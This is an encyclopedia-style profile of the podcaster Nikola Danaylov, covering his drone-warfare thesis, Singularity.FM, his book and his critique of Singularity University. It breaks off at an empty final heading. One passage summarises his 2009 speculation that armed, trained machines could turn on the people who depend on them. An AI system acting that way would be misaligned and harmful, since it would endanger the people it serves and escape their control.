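# Nikola Danaylov: Founder of Singularity Weblog, Host of Singularity.FM and Keynote Speaker

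## From Bulgaria to a thesis on drone warfare

Nikola Danaylov is a Bulgarian-born writer, interviewer and public speaker who lives in Toronto. He is best known for his long-running podcast, Singularity.FM, and its companion website, Singularity Weblog. Both deal with artificial intelligence and the technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The podcast has featured more than 300 long interviews since 2009, according to Singularity Weblog. Guests have included Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who is the singularity's best-known advocate; the linguist Noam Chomsky; and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research (Mind Matters, 2021).

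Danaylov is of interest mainly for his interviews. They began more than a decade before chatbots made AI a common topic, and the guests disagree with one another about nearly everything. The index of Singularity Weblog lists both Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularized the word "singularity", and Chomsky, whose episode is titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" Minsky and Vinge have since died, so their episodes now have some value as oral history.

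Danaylov's own life is less well documented, and nearly all of the record comes from him: his website, interviews, and short biographies on other sites that closely resemble his own. The fullest account is Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, a mid-2026 interview that introduced a course he was about to teach. In it he recalls events from twenty and thirty years earlier, and some of the details need checking against older pages.

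### The singularity and transhumanism

People use the word "singularity" for at least three ideas. The oldest is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good suggested that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become much more intelligent than people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. The argument depends heavily on each improvement not making the next one too much harder. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, the process stalls.

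Vinge popularized the word in 1983, in an article for *Omni* magazine, but he emphasized the limits of prediction. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which an outside observer cannot see into. His argument assumes only that people cannot work out what minds much greater than theirs will do, so it does not depend on a date or a particular mechanism. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to a distant future.

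Kurzweil bases his version of the singularity on trend lines. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Danaylov (2009), in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, a series of blog posts about military robots, quotes Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such far-reaching effects, that it permanently transforms people's lives.

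Simple mathematics shows why these ideas are separate. Ordinary exponential growth follows dI/dt = kI, where I is the level of capability and k is a constant. It has no mathematical singularity, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite at any date. Suppose instead that more capable machines also speed up their own rate of improvement, so that dI/dt = kI². The solution is then I = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity at a finite time T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the model must stop working before T. Still, it shows that an intelligence explosion requires a stronger assumption than a steady exponential trend. Kurzweil and Vinge also conflict, because Kurzweil uses his curves to describe life after the singularity in some detail, which Vinge's horizon is supposed to rule out.

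Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing. It is a position about what is good, whereas the singularity is a hypothesis about what will happen, and a person can hold either without the other. Someone might want drugs against ageing, for example, without expecting superhuman machines. Danaylov's early writing conflates the two. *Dawn of the Kill-Bots* uses "transhumanism" as the name for Kurzweil's argument that the singularity is the next step in evolution. Yet the same post describes hypothetical "neo-Luddites" who see the singularity coming and go to war to stop it, which means they accept the forecast but reject what transhumanists want.

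### Bulgaria, the army and Toronto

Danaylov grew up in communist Bulgaria and was 13 or 14 when the Iron Curtain collapsed. He remembers the Eastern Bloc as very strong in mathematics and the sciences, with roughly the same technology as the West, and he later used this comparison in his arguments about politics.

Bulgaria still had compulsory military service in the mid-1990s. Danaylov told Philosophy Portal that every man over 18 had to serve, either before or after university, and that those who did not win a university place straight out of school generally went directly into the army. He served, and describes the army as a place of large egos, loaded weapons and extreme stress, where asking questions was a poor survival strategy. His habit of asking them got him the nickname "Socrates".

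He moved to Canada in 1998, according to the biography on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov, M.A*, neither of which gives a reason. He took an honours BA in political science, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto, then an MA in political science at York University, in the same city. In the 2026 interview he says his master's degree was in International Relations. He is probably describing his specialism, since universities commonly teach international relations as a branch of political science, and he uses both names together later in the interview.

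His only technical training was an elective course in computer science, which he took to meet a science requirement. So he came to AI as a student of politics and philosophy, and his questions about it have mostly been political and philosophical. He finished the MA in 2008, during the financial crisis, and turned to blogging after a long, unsuccessful job search.

### Two books

By then Danaylov was already interested in the singularity. He told Philosophy Portal that around 2006 he happened to read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and *Accelerando*, a novel by the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross, one after the other. He came away feeling that he had to dedicate his life to the singularity and AI.

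*The Singularity Is Near* supports its argument with many charts that show some measure of technology, such as disk capacity or the number of components on a chip, growing exponentially. Danaylov singles out the chart that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, back to the computing machines that came before chips and forward beyond them. He credits it to Kathryn Myronuk, whom he later met at Singularity University, the Silicon Valley training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. *Accelerando* explores similar ideas in fiction. It follows three generations of one family through the singularity, from a near future that readers in 2006 could recognise to one in which machine intelligences dismantle the inner planets for raw material.

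Danaylov says the graphs impressed him intellectually but stayed "clinical" and remote. The novel presented the same curve through characters a reader could care about, which made it real to him. He concludes that people are "storied animals" and that facts are useless without a story to establish which ones matter, what counts as the goal and what as a side effect.

It is hard to dispute that a story makes an abstract trend easier to feel. His stronger claim, that facts have no use outside a story, needs more support than his own experience, which is itself unclear because he can't remember which of the books he read first. If he read Kurzweil's first, Stross's novel made the charts vivid for him. But if he started with the novel, the charts may have persuaded him that a story he had enjoyed could come true, and they would deserve much more of the credit.

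The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic of Kurzweil, offers better support for the bolder claim. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he grants that Kurzweil knows his curves hit snags, such as the Great Depression and the Second World War, and knows that no exponential lasts for ever. But Kurzweil sees steady progress with occasional setbacks, while Aaronson sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" in constant danger of being lost. Although they interpret much the same history differently, facts can still count against either interpretation, depending on whether the curves continue.

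Danaylov also calls the two books "basically the same exact book". They share a subject, but their outlooks are much less alike. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and flourish. Stross thinks the singularity, if it happens at all, may leave no room for humans, according to Singularity Weblog's summary of his interview with Danaylov.

Older pages describe this conversion somewhat differently. The Indiegogo and Lifeboat Foundation biographies say that he became deeply interested in the singularity at York. The show notes to a podcast interview that he reposted as *Nikola Danaylov on the Future Grind Podcast* (2018) say he discovered it through drone warfare, though they also list both books among the things he mentioned. These accounts are compatible if he read the books at about the time he was starting his graduate work, but it is unclear whether the books led him to military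 robots or the other way around.

### "Hacking Destiny"

Danaylov's graduate work was *Hacking Destiny: Critical Security at the Intersection of Human and Machine Intelligence*, which he dates to around 2007. His own pages differ on what kind of document it was. The About page of Singularity Weblog calls it a thesis, as he does in the 2026 interview, but the site's *Nikola Danaylov Media Page* calls it a graduate research paper and the Indiegogo biography calls it a research paper. The terms are not quite interchangeable, because in Canadian master's programmes a thesis is usually longer than a research paper and the student defends it before examiners.

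The argument is known from a summary Danaylov gave Philosophy Portal almost two decades later. He opposed what he remembers as the most popular theory in his department, Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations". Huntington, an American political scientist, argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultural and religious blocs, such as the West and the Islamic world, rather than between ideologies or economic systems. After the attacks of September 2001, many people saw the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that way. Danaylov argued that the weaponry was what was new in those wars. For the first time in history, he said, "increasingly automated machines are taking increasingly automated decisions" about whether a human being would live or die.

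The first part of *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, which he posted in December 2009, suggests that the summary he made long afterwards reports his old position fairly. It doesn't name Huntington or the York paper, but it argues in similar words that the two wars might turn out to be more than "a conflict between incompatible ideologies", and that later generations may remember them as the period when machines began to make "increasingly autonomous decisions about killing human beings".

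In the 2009 series, Danaylov compared military robots to industrial robots, which make more goods per hour than workers, at lower cost, and never join a union or draw a pension. He argued that military robots offer armies the same advantages in destruction, and also appeal to politicians because fewer of their own soldiers die. He concluded that military, political and economic incentives all pushed towards replacing most soldiers with machines.

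Danaylov then describes the spread of military robots. In November 2001, missiles from a CIA Predator drone killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, whom Danaylov describes as the first person officially reported to have been deliberately killed by a robot. The maker of the PackBot, a bomb-disposal ground robot, went from about a dozen units in 2003 to more than 1,500 by 2008. A rival company, Foster-Miller, built an armed robot called SWORDS that could carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher and cost about $200,000. The political scientist Singer (2009) wrote in *In the Loop* that the whole US military had a handful of drones and no ground robots at the invasion of Iraq, and more than 5,300 drones and roughly 12,000 ground robots by January 2009.

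This evidence shows that armed robots were spreading fast, but not that they were making decisions. Danaylov himself says that SWORDS and its successor could not fire on their own. A soldier with a laptop and a joystick gave the order, so that a human would judge the situation first. His case for machine decisions therefore relied on the Pentagon's goals. He quotes one of its officials, Gordon Johnson, predicting that robots under "supervised autonomy" would be able to carry out many infantry missions by 2015, which was far too early. The thesis was overstated as a description of Iraq and Afghanistan and works better as a forecast.

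The forecast has held up better than Johnson's date. Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises an autonomous system and can step in. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article in a US Marine Corps journal, describes operators as increasingly moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as AI gets faster and weapons more sophisticated.

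This does not necessarily count against Huntington. His theory is about who fights whom and why, while Danaylov's is about how the killing gets done and who, or what, makes the choice, so they could both be right about the same war. They disagree about which feature of it will matter most in a hundred years, and in 2007 there was no way to settle that.

Danaylov bet on the machines because of the singularity. In the last part of the series, he concedes that arming robots would not by itself threaten humanity. He thinks the danger comes from arming them while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are all advancing exponentially, so that the crude robots of 2009 have far more capable successors. He outlines several ways this could go wrong. A large enough war could destroy humanity or its capacity for further progress. Machines that people had trained and armed could turn on them once people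 depended on machines completely. Or people could fight one another over whether to let the singularity happen. Danaylov acknowledges that the series offers no policy to prevent any of this. He asks only that readers consider what the robots then being tried out in Iraq and Afghanistan might become.

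## "Socrates", the blog and the podcast

Danaylov stopped counting his job applications at 300. Although he had made the Dean's list and won academic awards, he got only one interview, and nobody called him afterwards. During his search, he told Philosophy Portal, he was reading Singularity Hub, a site about AI and transhumanist ideas, and saw that it wanted staff writers. He had recently written "Hacking Destiny" and thought he would be perfect for the job. A couple of weeks later he realised that Singularity Hub was not going to answer either. After another couple of weeks he realised that he might not need the site and could start his own blog.

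He seems to have held no grudge. In *Singularity 1on1 Launches Crowd-Funding Campaign*, Danaylov (2012) thanks Keith Kleiner, the founder of Singularity Hub, for inspiring him to start blogging and podcasting.

### From Singularity Symposium to Singularity.FM

His first site was Singularity Symposium. He wrote every page by hand in HTML, which he had to learn from scratch. The first 20 or 30 pages took about six months, and he estimates that 60 or 70 took between a year and a year and a half. Then he discovered WordPress, which let him publish a page as easily as typing a document.

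The blog opened on 21 October 2009 with a short post, Danaylov's *Welcome to Singularity Blog* (2009). A year and a half earlier was April 2008, around the end of his degree and before most of the job search, so he probably kept adding pages to the old site after starting the new one. The blog was part of the old site at first, and a mid-2010 podcast listing on Digital Podcast still links to it at an address under the Symposium's. By September 2012 he was calling it Singularity Weblog and it had its own address.

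Danaylov began listening to podcasts around 2009. He compares second-hand information to a game of broken telephone, and interviewing people seemed to him the best way to get close to the source. He knew nothing about microphones or editing, and he worried that listeners would dismiss him for his Bulgarian accent. After one or two recordings, he found it easier to talk to guests he could see, so he turned on a webcam, then decided he might as well publish the video too.

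The guest on the earliest dated episode, from 27 June 2010, was James Harvey, the Australian author of *Singularia*. Danaylov (2010), in *James Harvey*, introduces the episode as "my first singularity podcast". A second episode followed three days later. So the podcast is eight months younger than the blog, and the claim on Singularity Weblog that he has been interviewing people since 2009 is slightly wrong. He repeated the claim in March 2026, when he told listeners that he had spent 17 years interviewing thinkers on Singularity.FM.

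Podcast directories date the show too late. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* dates it from 2015 and lists 183 episodes for that year, or one every two days, almost certainly because Danaylov loaded older episodes into a new feed.

The podcast was still called Singularity 1 on 1 in September 2016, when Danaylov was raising money under that name. The introduction to his book, which he posted on 31 January 2017, uses the name Singularity.FM. He probably renamed the podcast between those dates, although he revised the page in 2026 and could have updated the name then.

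He eventually closed Singularity Symposium and lost control of its web address. Someone else rebuilt the site from the Internet Archive and added gambling links to profit from the site's good Google ranking. Danaylov says this annoys him a lot.

### The man with the questions

Danaylov originally called himself "Socrates" online because he did not want his own name on a project that might turn out to be an embarrassment. He was thinking of the well-known cartoon about how nobody on the internet knows you're a dog. The name was his army nickname, which his comrades had meant as an insult, but he had come to think it might be accurate.

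In the first blog post, Danaylov writes about himself in the third person as Socrates, who "will not shy to provide his opinion" but does not claim that it is superior. The post describes the blog as a stage for a "Singularity Symposium" that anyone can join. He was still signing posts as Socrates in December 2012, although his fundraising page had already given his full name. By then the pseudonym described how he wanted to work and no longer hid his identity.

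For Danaylov, a Socratic host provides the setting and the questions and leaves the conclusions to everyone else. He calls himself a midwife to other people's ideas. The setting is a symposium, which in ancient Greece meant a drinking party, and he hopes people will leave his with some new insight.

Both images come from Plato, whose Socrates is less accommodating than Danaylov's. Danaylov told Philosophy Portal that Socrates hosted the party in the *Symposium*, but the host is the poet Agathon. Socrates is a guest who arrives late, refutes Agathon's speech with a few questions and then gives a long speech himself. The midwife comes from the *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates says that the most important part of his craft is testing whether a newborn idea is sound or a phantom. Danaylov's version, in which Socrates taught nobody anything and "just created the atmosphere", omits this testing,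 which all three of Theaetetus's main definitions of knowledge fail.

Someone with declared views can still be a midwife in Plato's sense, and may even use those views to find the weak point in an argument. He does the job badly if he goes easy on an idea because he likes it or likes the person who holds it.

Danaylov admitted to something like this in his first episode. He did not accept all of Harvey's arguments, but he "felt a deep connection" and hoped they would become friends. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, Danaylov (2010) confesses to "Socrates' failure to live up fully to his name" and says his guest, a spokesman for the Singularity Institute, was eloquent enough for both of them.

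Danaylov disagreed with his guest in the interview with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. He had sought Lanier out after watching videos in which Lanier called the singularity a new religion for geeks. Danaylov puts that claim in the headline of his introduction, *Jaron Lanier* (Socrates, 2011), and then rejects it. He praises Lanier's book, says that Lanier's reasoning in the conversation was less sound, and suggests that his own "arguably poor questions" may be to blame.

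Danaylov deserves some credit for inviting Lanier, a critic, and putting his thesis in the headline. But he never identifies which step in Lanier's reasoning he found weak, and he passes judgement in an introduction, where Lanier could not reply. Plato's Socrates would have raised the objection with Lanier directly. Danaylov's own views have also moved much closer to Lanier's since. In 2026 he told Philosophy Portal that Kurzweil's picture of the future is religious in character and, like religion, promises immortality and abundance.

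Listeners describe Danaylov as willing to press guests. One of them, Tony Roud, cites the interview with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns against addictive technology, as proof that Danaylov will "hold people to account" even when he respects them. Another, Enrique Graziano, says that he politely challenges each guest with the views of previous ones. Both comments come from Singularity Weblog's *Testimonials*, where Danaylov chose what to print. Still, Graziano describes a good technique, because a host who asks Kurzweil to answer Chomsky's objection can test the idea without having to argue for his own position.

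Danaylov shares his opinions much more freely outside the interviews. Mind Matters' *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov* (2021) describes a part of his book in which he sympathises with people who fear the singularity and then gives them reasons not to, including immortality and utopia. The article is a critical profile from the Discovery Institute, a think tank known for promoting intelligent design. In a solo episode in 2026, he urged listeners to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that year that his goal is "not to tell you what to think". The 2009 formula, opinions without any claim to superiority, describes him better.

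Danaylov seems aware that asking questions can be a way to avoid exposure. In *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1*, he introduced an interview in which he was the guest and wrote that it would make him answer questions "rather than let me hide in asking them" (Danaylov, 2016).

### Long conversations

In that same interview he explained why he had chosen what he calls a long, "anti-TED-type" format. TED, a conference series, limits its talks to about 18 minutes, and its speakers normally take no questions. Danaylov's episodes have a median length of an hour, according to Play Podcasts, and one in February 2026 ran for just over three. The length suits his purpose because a host needs time to hear an answer, notice what is missing and ask about it. In 2012 he advertised the show's authenticity and "total transparency", which suggests that he edited it lightly, although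 he had to learn to edit both sound and video.

Danaylov prepares thoroughly for his interviews. He read the physicist Lawrence Krauss's book in full before interviewing him, but he says they both still struggled. Krauss had just come from a dental operation, and Danaylov had a bad headache. A reader's review on Singularity Weblog's *Buy The Book* praises him for asking "both the hard and the dummy questions". The dummy questions probably help because he isn't a specialist, while many of his guests are.

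Danaylov says he often cringes at his interviews from 10 or 15 years ago, when he made two or three hundred conversational mistakes per episode and as many technical ones. He hopes he is now down to 50 or 60 of each. He is unlikely to have counted, so the numbers are best read as a joke with a serious point. He has also recorded five or six interviews that he never published, each for a different reason, and calls them "a complete disaster". He puts the failure rate at about 2 percent, which is consistent with a total of a little over 300 interviews.

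At least one published episode was an April Fool's prank. In episode 208 (by Singularity Weblog's numbering), a Dr. Amish Patel announces proof that the universe is a simulation. He and Danaylov discuss the prank in episode 209.

### Who paid for it

All of this has been free to the audience. Danaylov takes no advertising and does not rely on major sponsors. On Singularity Weblog's donation page, he asks for one-off gifts, monthly payments through Patreon, or cryptocurrency. He writes there that blogging and podcasting have been his full-time occupation for the past 13 years and that donations are vital to the work.

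He twice tried to raise a larger sum. In September 2012 he asked for $30,000 on Indiegogo to make the next 30 episodes. He had been turning down most invitations to record in person because he could not afford the travel. He also wanted to get better equipment and attend conferences, where he found it easiest to recruit guests.

The second appeal was more desperate. In *Make or Break the Singularity 1on1*, Danaylov (2016) warned that if he raised less than $50,000 there was "a good chance" he would have to give up blogging and podcasting and earn his living another way. With $50,000 he would continue in audio only. With $100,000 he could keep travelling to film guests, and with $200,000 he would buy a three-camera set-up and release about 250 hours of past video for anyone to reuse. With $300,000 he would go anywhere to interview anyone for several years, and license all future episodes for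 reuse too. The podcast continued after the appeal, still with video.

He had other income. *Socrates Gets Interviewed on the Futurology Podcast* (Danaylov, 2013) quotes that show's host describing him as someone who makes his living by blogging, podcasting and attending singularity-related events around the world. Keynote speaking later became the commercial side of his work. The Singularity Weblog home page promotes the podcast's audience figures alongside an invitation to book Danaylov, so the free interviews also advertise his paid talks. That is a reasonable way to fund a podcast, but it gives him a motive to make the figures sound impressive.

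### *Conversations with the Future*

In December 2012 Danaylov told the hosts of FastForward Radio, another web show about technology, that he was thinking of writing a book the following year on the thesis that "technology is a magnifying mirror". The book he published instead, *Conversations with the Future: 21 Visions for the 21st Century*, grew out of the podcast. He self-published the 502-page book through Amazon's CreateSpace in January 2017, five months after the make-or-break appeal.

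The book collects the views of 20 guests, including Kurzweil, Vinge and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. The title refers to 21 visions, and the last may be Danaylov's own. He cut and edited the conversations to fit the book, and he sends readers to the podcast for the full versions. He also wrote an introduction, an epilogue and a foreword about how he came to do this work.

The introduction, which he posted online as *Why the Future adds 0* (Danaylov, 2017), opens with the legend of a king who owes a sage one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice the previous amount for each square after it. The whole board needs 2^64 − 1 grains, or about 18 billion billion. Danaylov gives that total correctly, but he puts the fortieth square at a billion grains, when it would hold 2^39, or about 550 billion. The error somewhat supports his argument that people underestimate repeated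 doubling.

He then argues that the future will add a zero to civilisation rather than another 1. People will get ten times the information, ten times as fast, and have a tenth of the time to make decisions. He gives no basis for the factor of ten, and civilisation isn't bound by a rule like the one the king agreed to for the rice. But his advice doesn't depend on the number. He tells readers to slow down and decide what future they want before they try to keep up.

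He deliberately kept the word "singularity" out of the title, even though his website and podcast both had it in their names. He writes that the concept is like a pair of coloured glasses or a camera lens of fixed focal length, useful for a while but better if you can take it off. He got the comparison from a guest, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder.

His biographies call the book a number-one bestseller without naming a list. Amazon ranks books separately in many narrow categories, so the phrase could describe anything from a real success to a few hours at the top of one small category.

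### Checking the numbers

The claim of more than 300 interviews is close to the truth. Play Podcasts lists 335 episodes up to May 2026, but some are not interviews. In September 2012 Danaylov counted over 90 episodes but only 70 interviews. Later episodes include a Thanksgiving message, a talk, an interview of Danaylov, a keynote speech and two short monologues. Subtracting these six and about 20 from the early years leaves a little over 300 interviews at best. The About page of Singularity Weblog gives the figure as over 300 people, which is doubtful because some guests have returned, including the historian Ada Palmer, who has appeared three times.

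The audience figures are harder to check because they all come from him and the unit changes. In September 2012 he reported more than 100,000 views on YouTube and 260,000 audio downloads. By August 2016 the figure was 4 million "views" on YouTube and iTunes combined. Gerd Leonhard's *Nikola Danaylov*, a speaker profile on another futurist's website, also gives 4 million. Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov* is nearly identical but gives 5 million. The home page of Singularity Weblog now lists 7 million "downloads".

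These numbers are at least consistent with one another. Going from 360,000 to 4 million in 47 months takes about 77,000 plays a month, which is believable for someone who said in 2016 that he reached well over 100,000 people a month across all his work. If the 7 million is current, though, the podcast has added only about 25,000 plays a month since reaching 4 million, and it grew fastest before the recent boom in AI. His mailing list also appears to have grown slowly, from more than 2,000 email and feed subscribers in 2012 to the over 3,000 newsletter subscribers the site now advertises.

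Danaylov's claim that the show was first has also broadened over the years. In 2012 he called it the first podcast "of its kind". The About page now calls it the world's first on the singularity, artificial intelligence and the future of humanity, and Leonhard's profile calls it the first in the world "on topics such as AI". It may well have been the first interview series with the singularity in its name. The broadest version of the claim is hard to believe, because by June 2010 people had been making podcasts for about six years and AI was not an obscure subject.

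The nickname "the Larry King of the Singularity" comes from an undated testimonial by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies the dangers of AI. Yampolskiy had been a guest on the podcast in August 2013, and had attended the same Singularity University programme as Danaylov, a year after him. By 2016 Danaylov was writing that "some" had called him this, and his About page now presents the nickname as something he earned through coverage by the BBC, WIRED and others. The comparison is a little odd, because King, who interviewed celebrities and politicians on CNN for 25 years, was famous for not reading his guests' books.

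Outside opinion is scarce, and some of it is less independent than it looks. In ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016), a post supporting the second appeal, the technology consultant Stephen Arnold writes that "from my vantage point" the site's value lies more in its questions than in its answers. Apart from that phrase, the sentence is almost word for word from Danaylov's first blog post. The host of TechEmergence (2016) is a better source because his podcast mostly interviewed AI executives, which gave him some basis for comparison. He introduced Danaylov as someone who had "interviewed more futurists than anyone else I know".

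## Singularity University and the case against a single future

Danaylov applied to Singularity University (SU) three times for a place on its Graduate Studies Program, a ten-week summer course at NASA's Ames Research Center in California for people who hoped to use new technology against large social problems. His video for the 2011 course, *Don't Accept Me to Singularity University*, gave ten reasons to turn him down. In *Top 5 Tips for Applying to Singularity University*, Danaylov (2012) explains that he interviewed as many well-known believers in the singularity as he could on his podcast, then asked the three he got on with best for letters of reference.

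Singularity University (SU) put Danaylov on its waiting list, then gave him a no-show's place on a full scholarship less than 36 hours before the course began. Some of his biographies say only that SU accepted him, while the one at Lifeboat Foundation says he completed the programme. His 2012 post looks back on the ten weeks he spent there, which suggests that he did complete it.

He came home enthusiastic about SU, where he had met Kurzweil, its other founder Peter Diamandis, and Steve Wozniak of Apple. He called the course one of the most inspiring periods of his life. But in his last tip to applicants, he wrote that SU is "really just a tool" and that the goal was to change a billion lives for the better. Four years later he accused SU of forgetting the difference between the tool and the goal.

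In between, or not long afterwards, Danaylov interviewed the Toronto science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder. By his own account, this could have been any time from about 2012 to 2016. He told Philosophy Portal that for four or five years before that conversation he had been "a one point of view, one model kind of person". Schroeder thought the singularity was a good model but advised him to treat it as one camera lens among several. A wide-angle lens stresses the foreground, a telephoto lens brings the background closer, and a photographer who changes lenses learns more about the scene.

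That is advice about models. Photographers with different lenses still see one scene, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the future itself could go many ways. Danaylov also came to believe that it could, but he needed other arguments.

### The talk in Rotterdam

SingularityU NL, SU's Dutch branch, hosted Danaylov's attack on SU at a free event in Rotterdam on 17 November 2015. It promised its members a "provocative deconstruction" of both the singularity and SU. A week beforehand, Danaylov (2015) reported in *My Journey to Singularity and Beyond* that the event had 200 registrations for a hall that held about 300. He used three books as evidence: Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Diamandis's *Abundance*, and *Exponential Organizations*, co-written by Yuri van Geest, who interviewed him that night.

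Danaylov (2015) gives the text of the talk in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. He said he very much hoped he was wrong, then measured SU against its own books and mission.

Danaylov began with the name, because Salim Ismail, SU's first executive director, often said in presentations that SU was not a university and not really about the singularity. Danaylov compared this to chocolate fudge that contains neither chocolate nor fudge. A blogger in Dresden, who had won a place on the 2011 course but could not raise $25,000 at a week's notice, replied that Kurzweil had never made the singularity the focus. Scientific American's *Singularity University*, a report on the 2009 launch, supports the blogger's claim and quotes Kurzweil on applying fast-growing information technologies to "the pressing problems of humanity".

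So SU had not drifted from its purpose, although its name was still misleading. Danaylov's more substantial complaint, which the reply does not address, was that SU looked only 5 to 15 years ahead and never asked what would happen to capitalism as the singularity approached. He called capitalism the best system so far but expected it to change radically or die within his lifetime. He thought an institution named after the singularity was the obvious place to discuss that.

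Danaylov summed up SU's business model as "create scarcity to sell abundance". Diamandis's book argues that technology makes scarce things plentiful. Yet SU, according to Danaylov, was withholding hundreds of lecture videos because some of its faculty feared nobody would pay to attend if they could watch at home. MIT, Stanford and Harvard had the same worry and put courses online anyway. Volunteers who ran SU's local chapters needed a licence, and headquarters had to approve their speakers.

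He said SU had first charged around $100,000 for an event, then $200,000, and was now asking between $250,000 and $500,000. He gave no source for these figures, which are prices for a whole event, not the fee for one person on a course.

The Dresden blogger defended the fees as a way to ration demand. SU had more applicants for its executive course than it could teach well, and the blogger remembered a manufacturing workshop where attendance doubled at the same price and which became too crowded to recommend. This is a good defence of charging for seats, which are limited, but not for videos, which cost almost nothing to show to another viewer. The blogger said that SU had published some lectures in its early days and later had to withdraw a few over copyright, and suggested that other lecturers may not have wanted theirs to circulate. That would make the scarcity of videos less deliberate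 than Danaylov claimed, though it doesn't explain why SU didn't get permission to publish new lectures.

The blogger also pointed out that Google was by then paying for all 80 places on the summer course. Danaylov had told his audience that SU gave people without money "no help whatsoever". This was untrue, since he had attended on a full scholarship himself.

### Could SU scale?

SU admired what it called "exponential organisations", whose output grows far faster than their staff and resources because they use scalable technology. Danaylov said he had never met a teacher or student who thought SU was one, and that Ismail had admitted in an interview with him that it wasn't. SU taught people by bringing them to a building, a model that is a thousand years old. Wikipedia and Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online, reached far more people with less hype.

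He went further and claimed that SU was already seeing diminishing returns, but he offered no data. He was more convincing on the lack of variety in SU's projects. Its students were expected to have an idea, start a company and sell a product, with SU taking 5 percent. The internet, the World Wide Web and Wikipedia would not have fit this model.

The blogger answered that ordinary businesses did not yet understand exponential technology, so it made sense for SU to keep selling its services in the ordinary way for a while. One could add that SU did not have to be exponential itself to teach others how. But SU was telling its clients that they had to become exponential or face ruin. If SU could prosper without becoming exponential, perhaps its clients could too, and the warning was worth less than they were paying for it.

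Danaylov also judged SU by its own goal of "positively impacting 1 billion people within 10 years". After seven years, he said, SU should have reached 125 to 250 million. He didn't show the arithmetic, but if the number doubled every year to reach a billion in year ten, it would be 125 million in year seven and 250 million in year eight. He thought SU was far short of that, and he could not name one grand challenge on which it had made a measurable difference.

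It is hard to say what would count as success, because SU also set the billion as a target for its start-ups, whose ten years would begin later, and because a person can be "impacted" without ever hearing of SU. A decade after the talk, Singularity University (2025) said it had inspired more than 200,000 leaders. Each of them would have to improve the lives of 5,000 people to make a billion. The head of a large company or a health ministry might manage that, but a count of inspired leaders does not show that any of them did.

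SU's president, Rob Nail, called about a day and a half after the text appeared. By Danaylov's account, Nail told him he had made some good points and some bad ones but didn't specify which, and they agreed to begin a process in which Danaylov would be "enlightened" about his mistakes. IEET's *Socrates Deconstructs Singularity University* (2015), a reprint on a transhumanist think tank's website, carries the same note two weeks later. In his own copy, last revised in November 2018, Danaylov still promises more news and has added no corrections. Any good answers Nail may have had never became part of the public argument.

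### The guess about Google

Danaylov asked what SU was about, if not the singularity, abundance or exponential organisations. He suggested, in what he called a "totally outlandish hypothesis", that its leaders were preparing it for sale, most likely to Google. He based this guess on his impression of SU's direction and of how Silicon Valley companies usually end.

Google stopped funding the summer course in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019). Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, disputed the impression that Google had simply withdrawn. He said that SU had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the course, and that Google was still supporting another of its start-up schemes.

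Singularity University's *$32 Million in Series B Funding, with WestRiver Group and Boeing* (2018) announced a round led by an investment firm and an aircraft manufacturer. The following year, the technology services company Globant (2019) agreed to invest in SU by buying a note, not to acquire it. Nail left that November, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that about 60 jobs would be cut. SU had also faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination, none of which Danaylov had raised in Rotterdam.

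SU survived. Its profile *Aaron Vaccaro*, about its president since 2023, says WestRiver has been SU's lead investor since 2016 and Vaccaro is still an operating partner there. Danaylov was therefore wrong about Google and, so far, about a sale, but right that SU would become more of a business.

The prices support what he said. The summer course cost $25,000 at launch and became free to students under Google's sponsorship, but by 2019 its successor cost $30,000. The free course, the blogger's best counterexample, had therefore depended on one donor. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* now charges $15,900 for five days and takes up to 120 people, so a full session would bring in about $1.9 million before discounts. Nail is one of the experts who teach it.

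SU eventually moved somewhat closer to his position on scarcity. In August 2025 it began selling online courses, starting at $449, and advertised them as "previously exclusive content". That is much cheaper than a week in California, but still not the open access he had asked for.

By then Danaylov had a deeper objection. In *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (2018), he attacked SU's new slogan, "Be Exponential", writing that the Black Death was exponential and al-Qaeda was innovative. He argued that SU had replaced its end, solving humanity's grand challenges, with being exponential, which is at best a means. The slogan gives SU's followers very little guidance, since it applies equally well to a plague, though SU could fairly answer that nobody reads it as praise for one.

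### Six epochs

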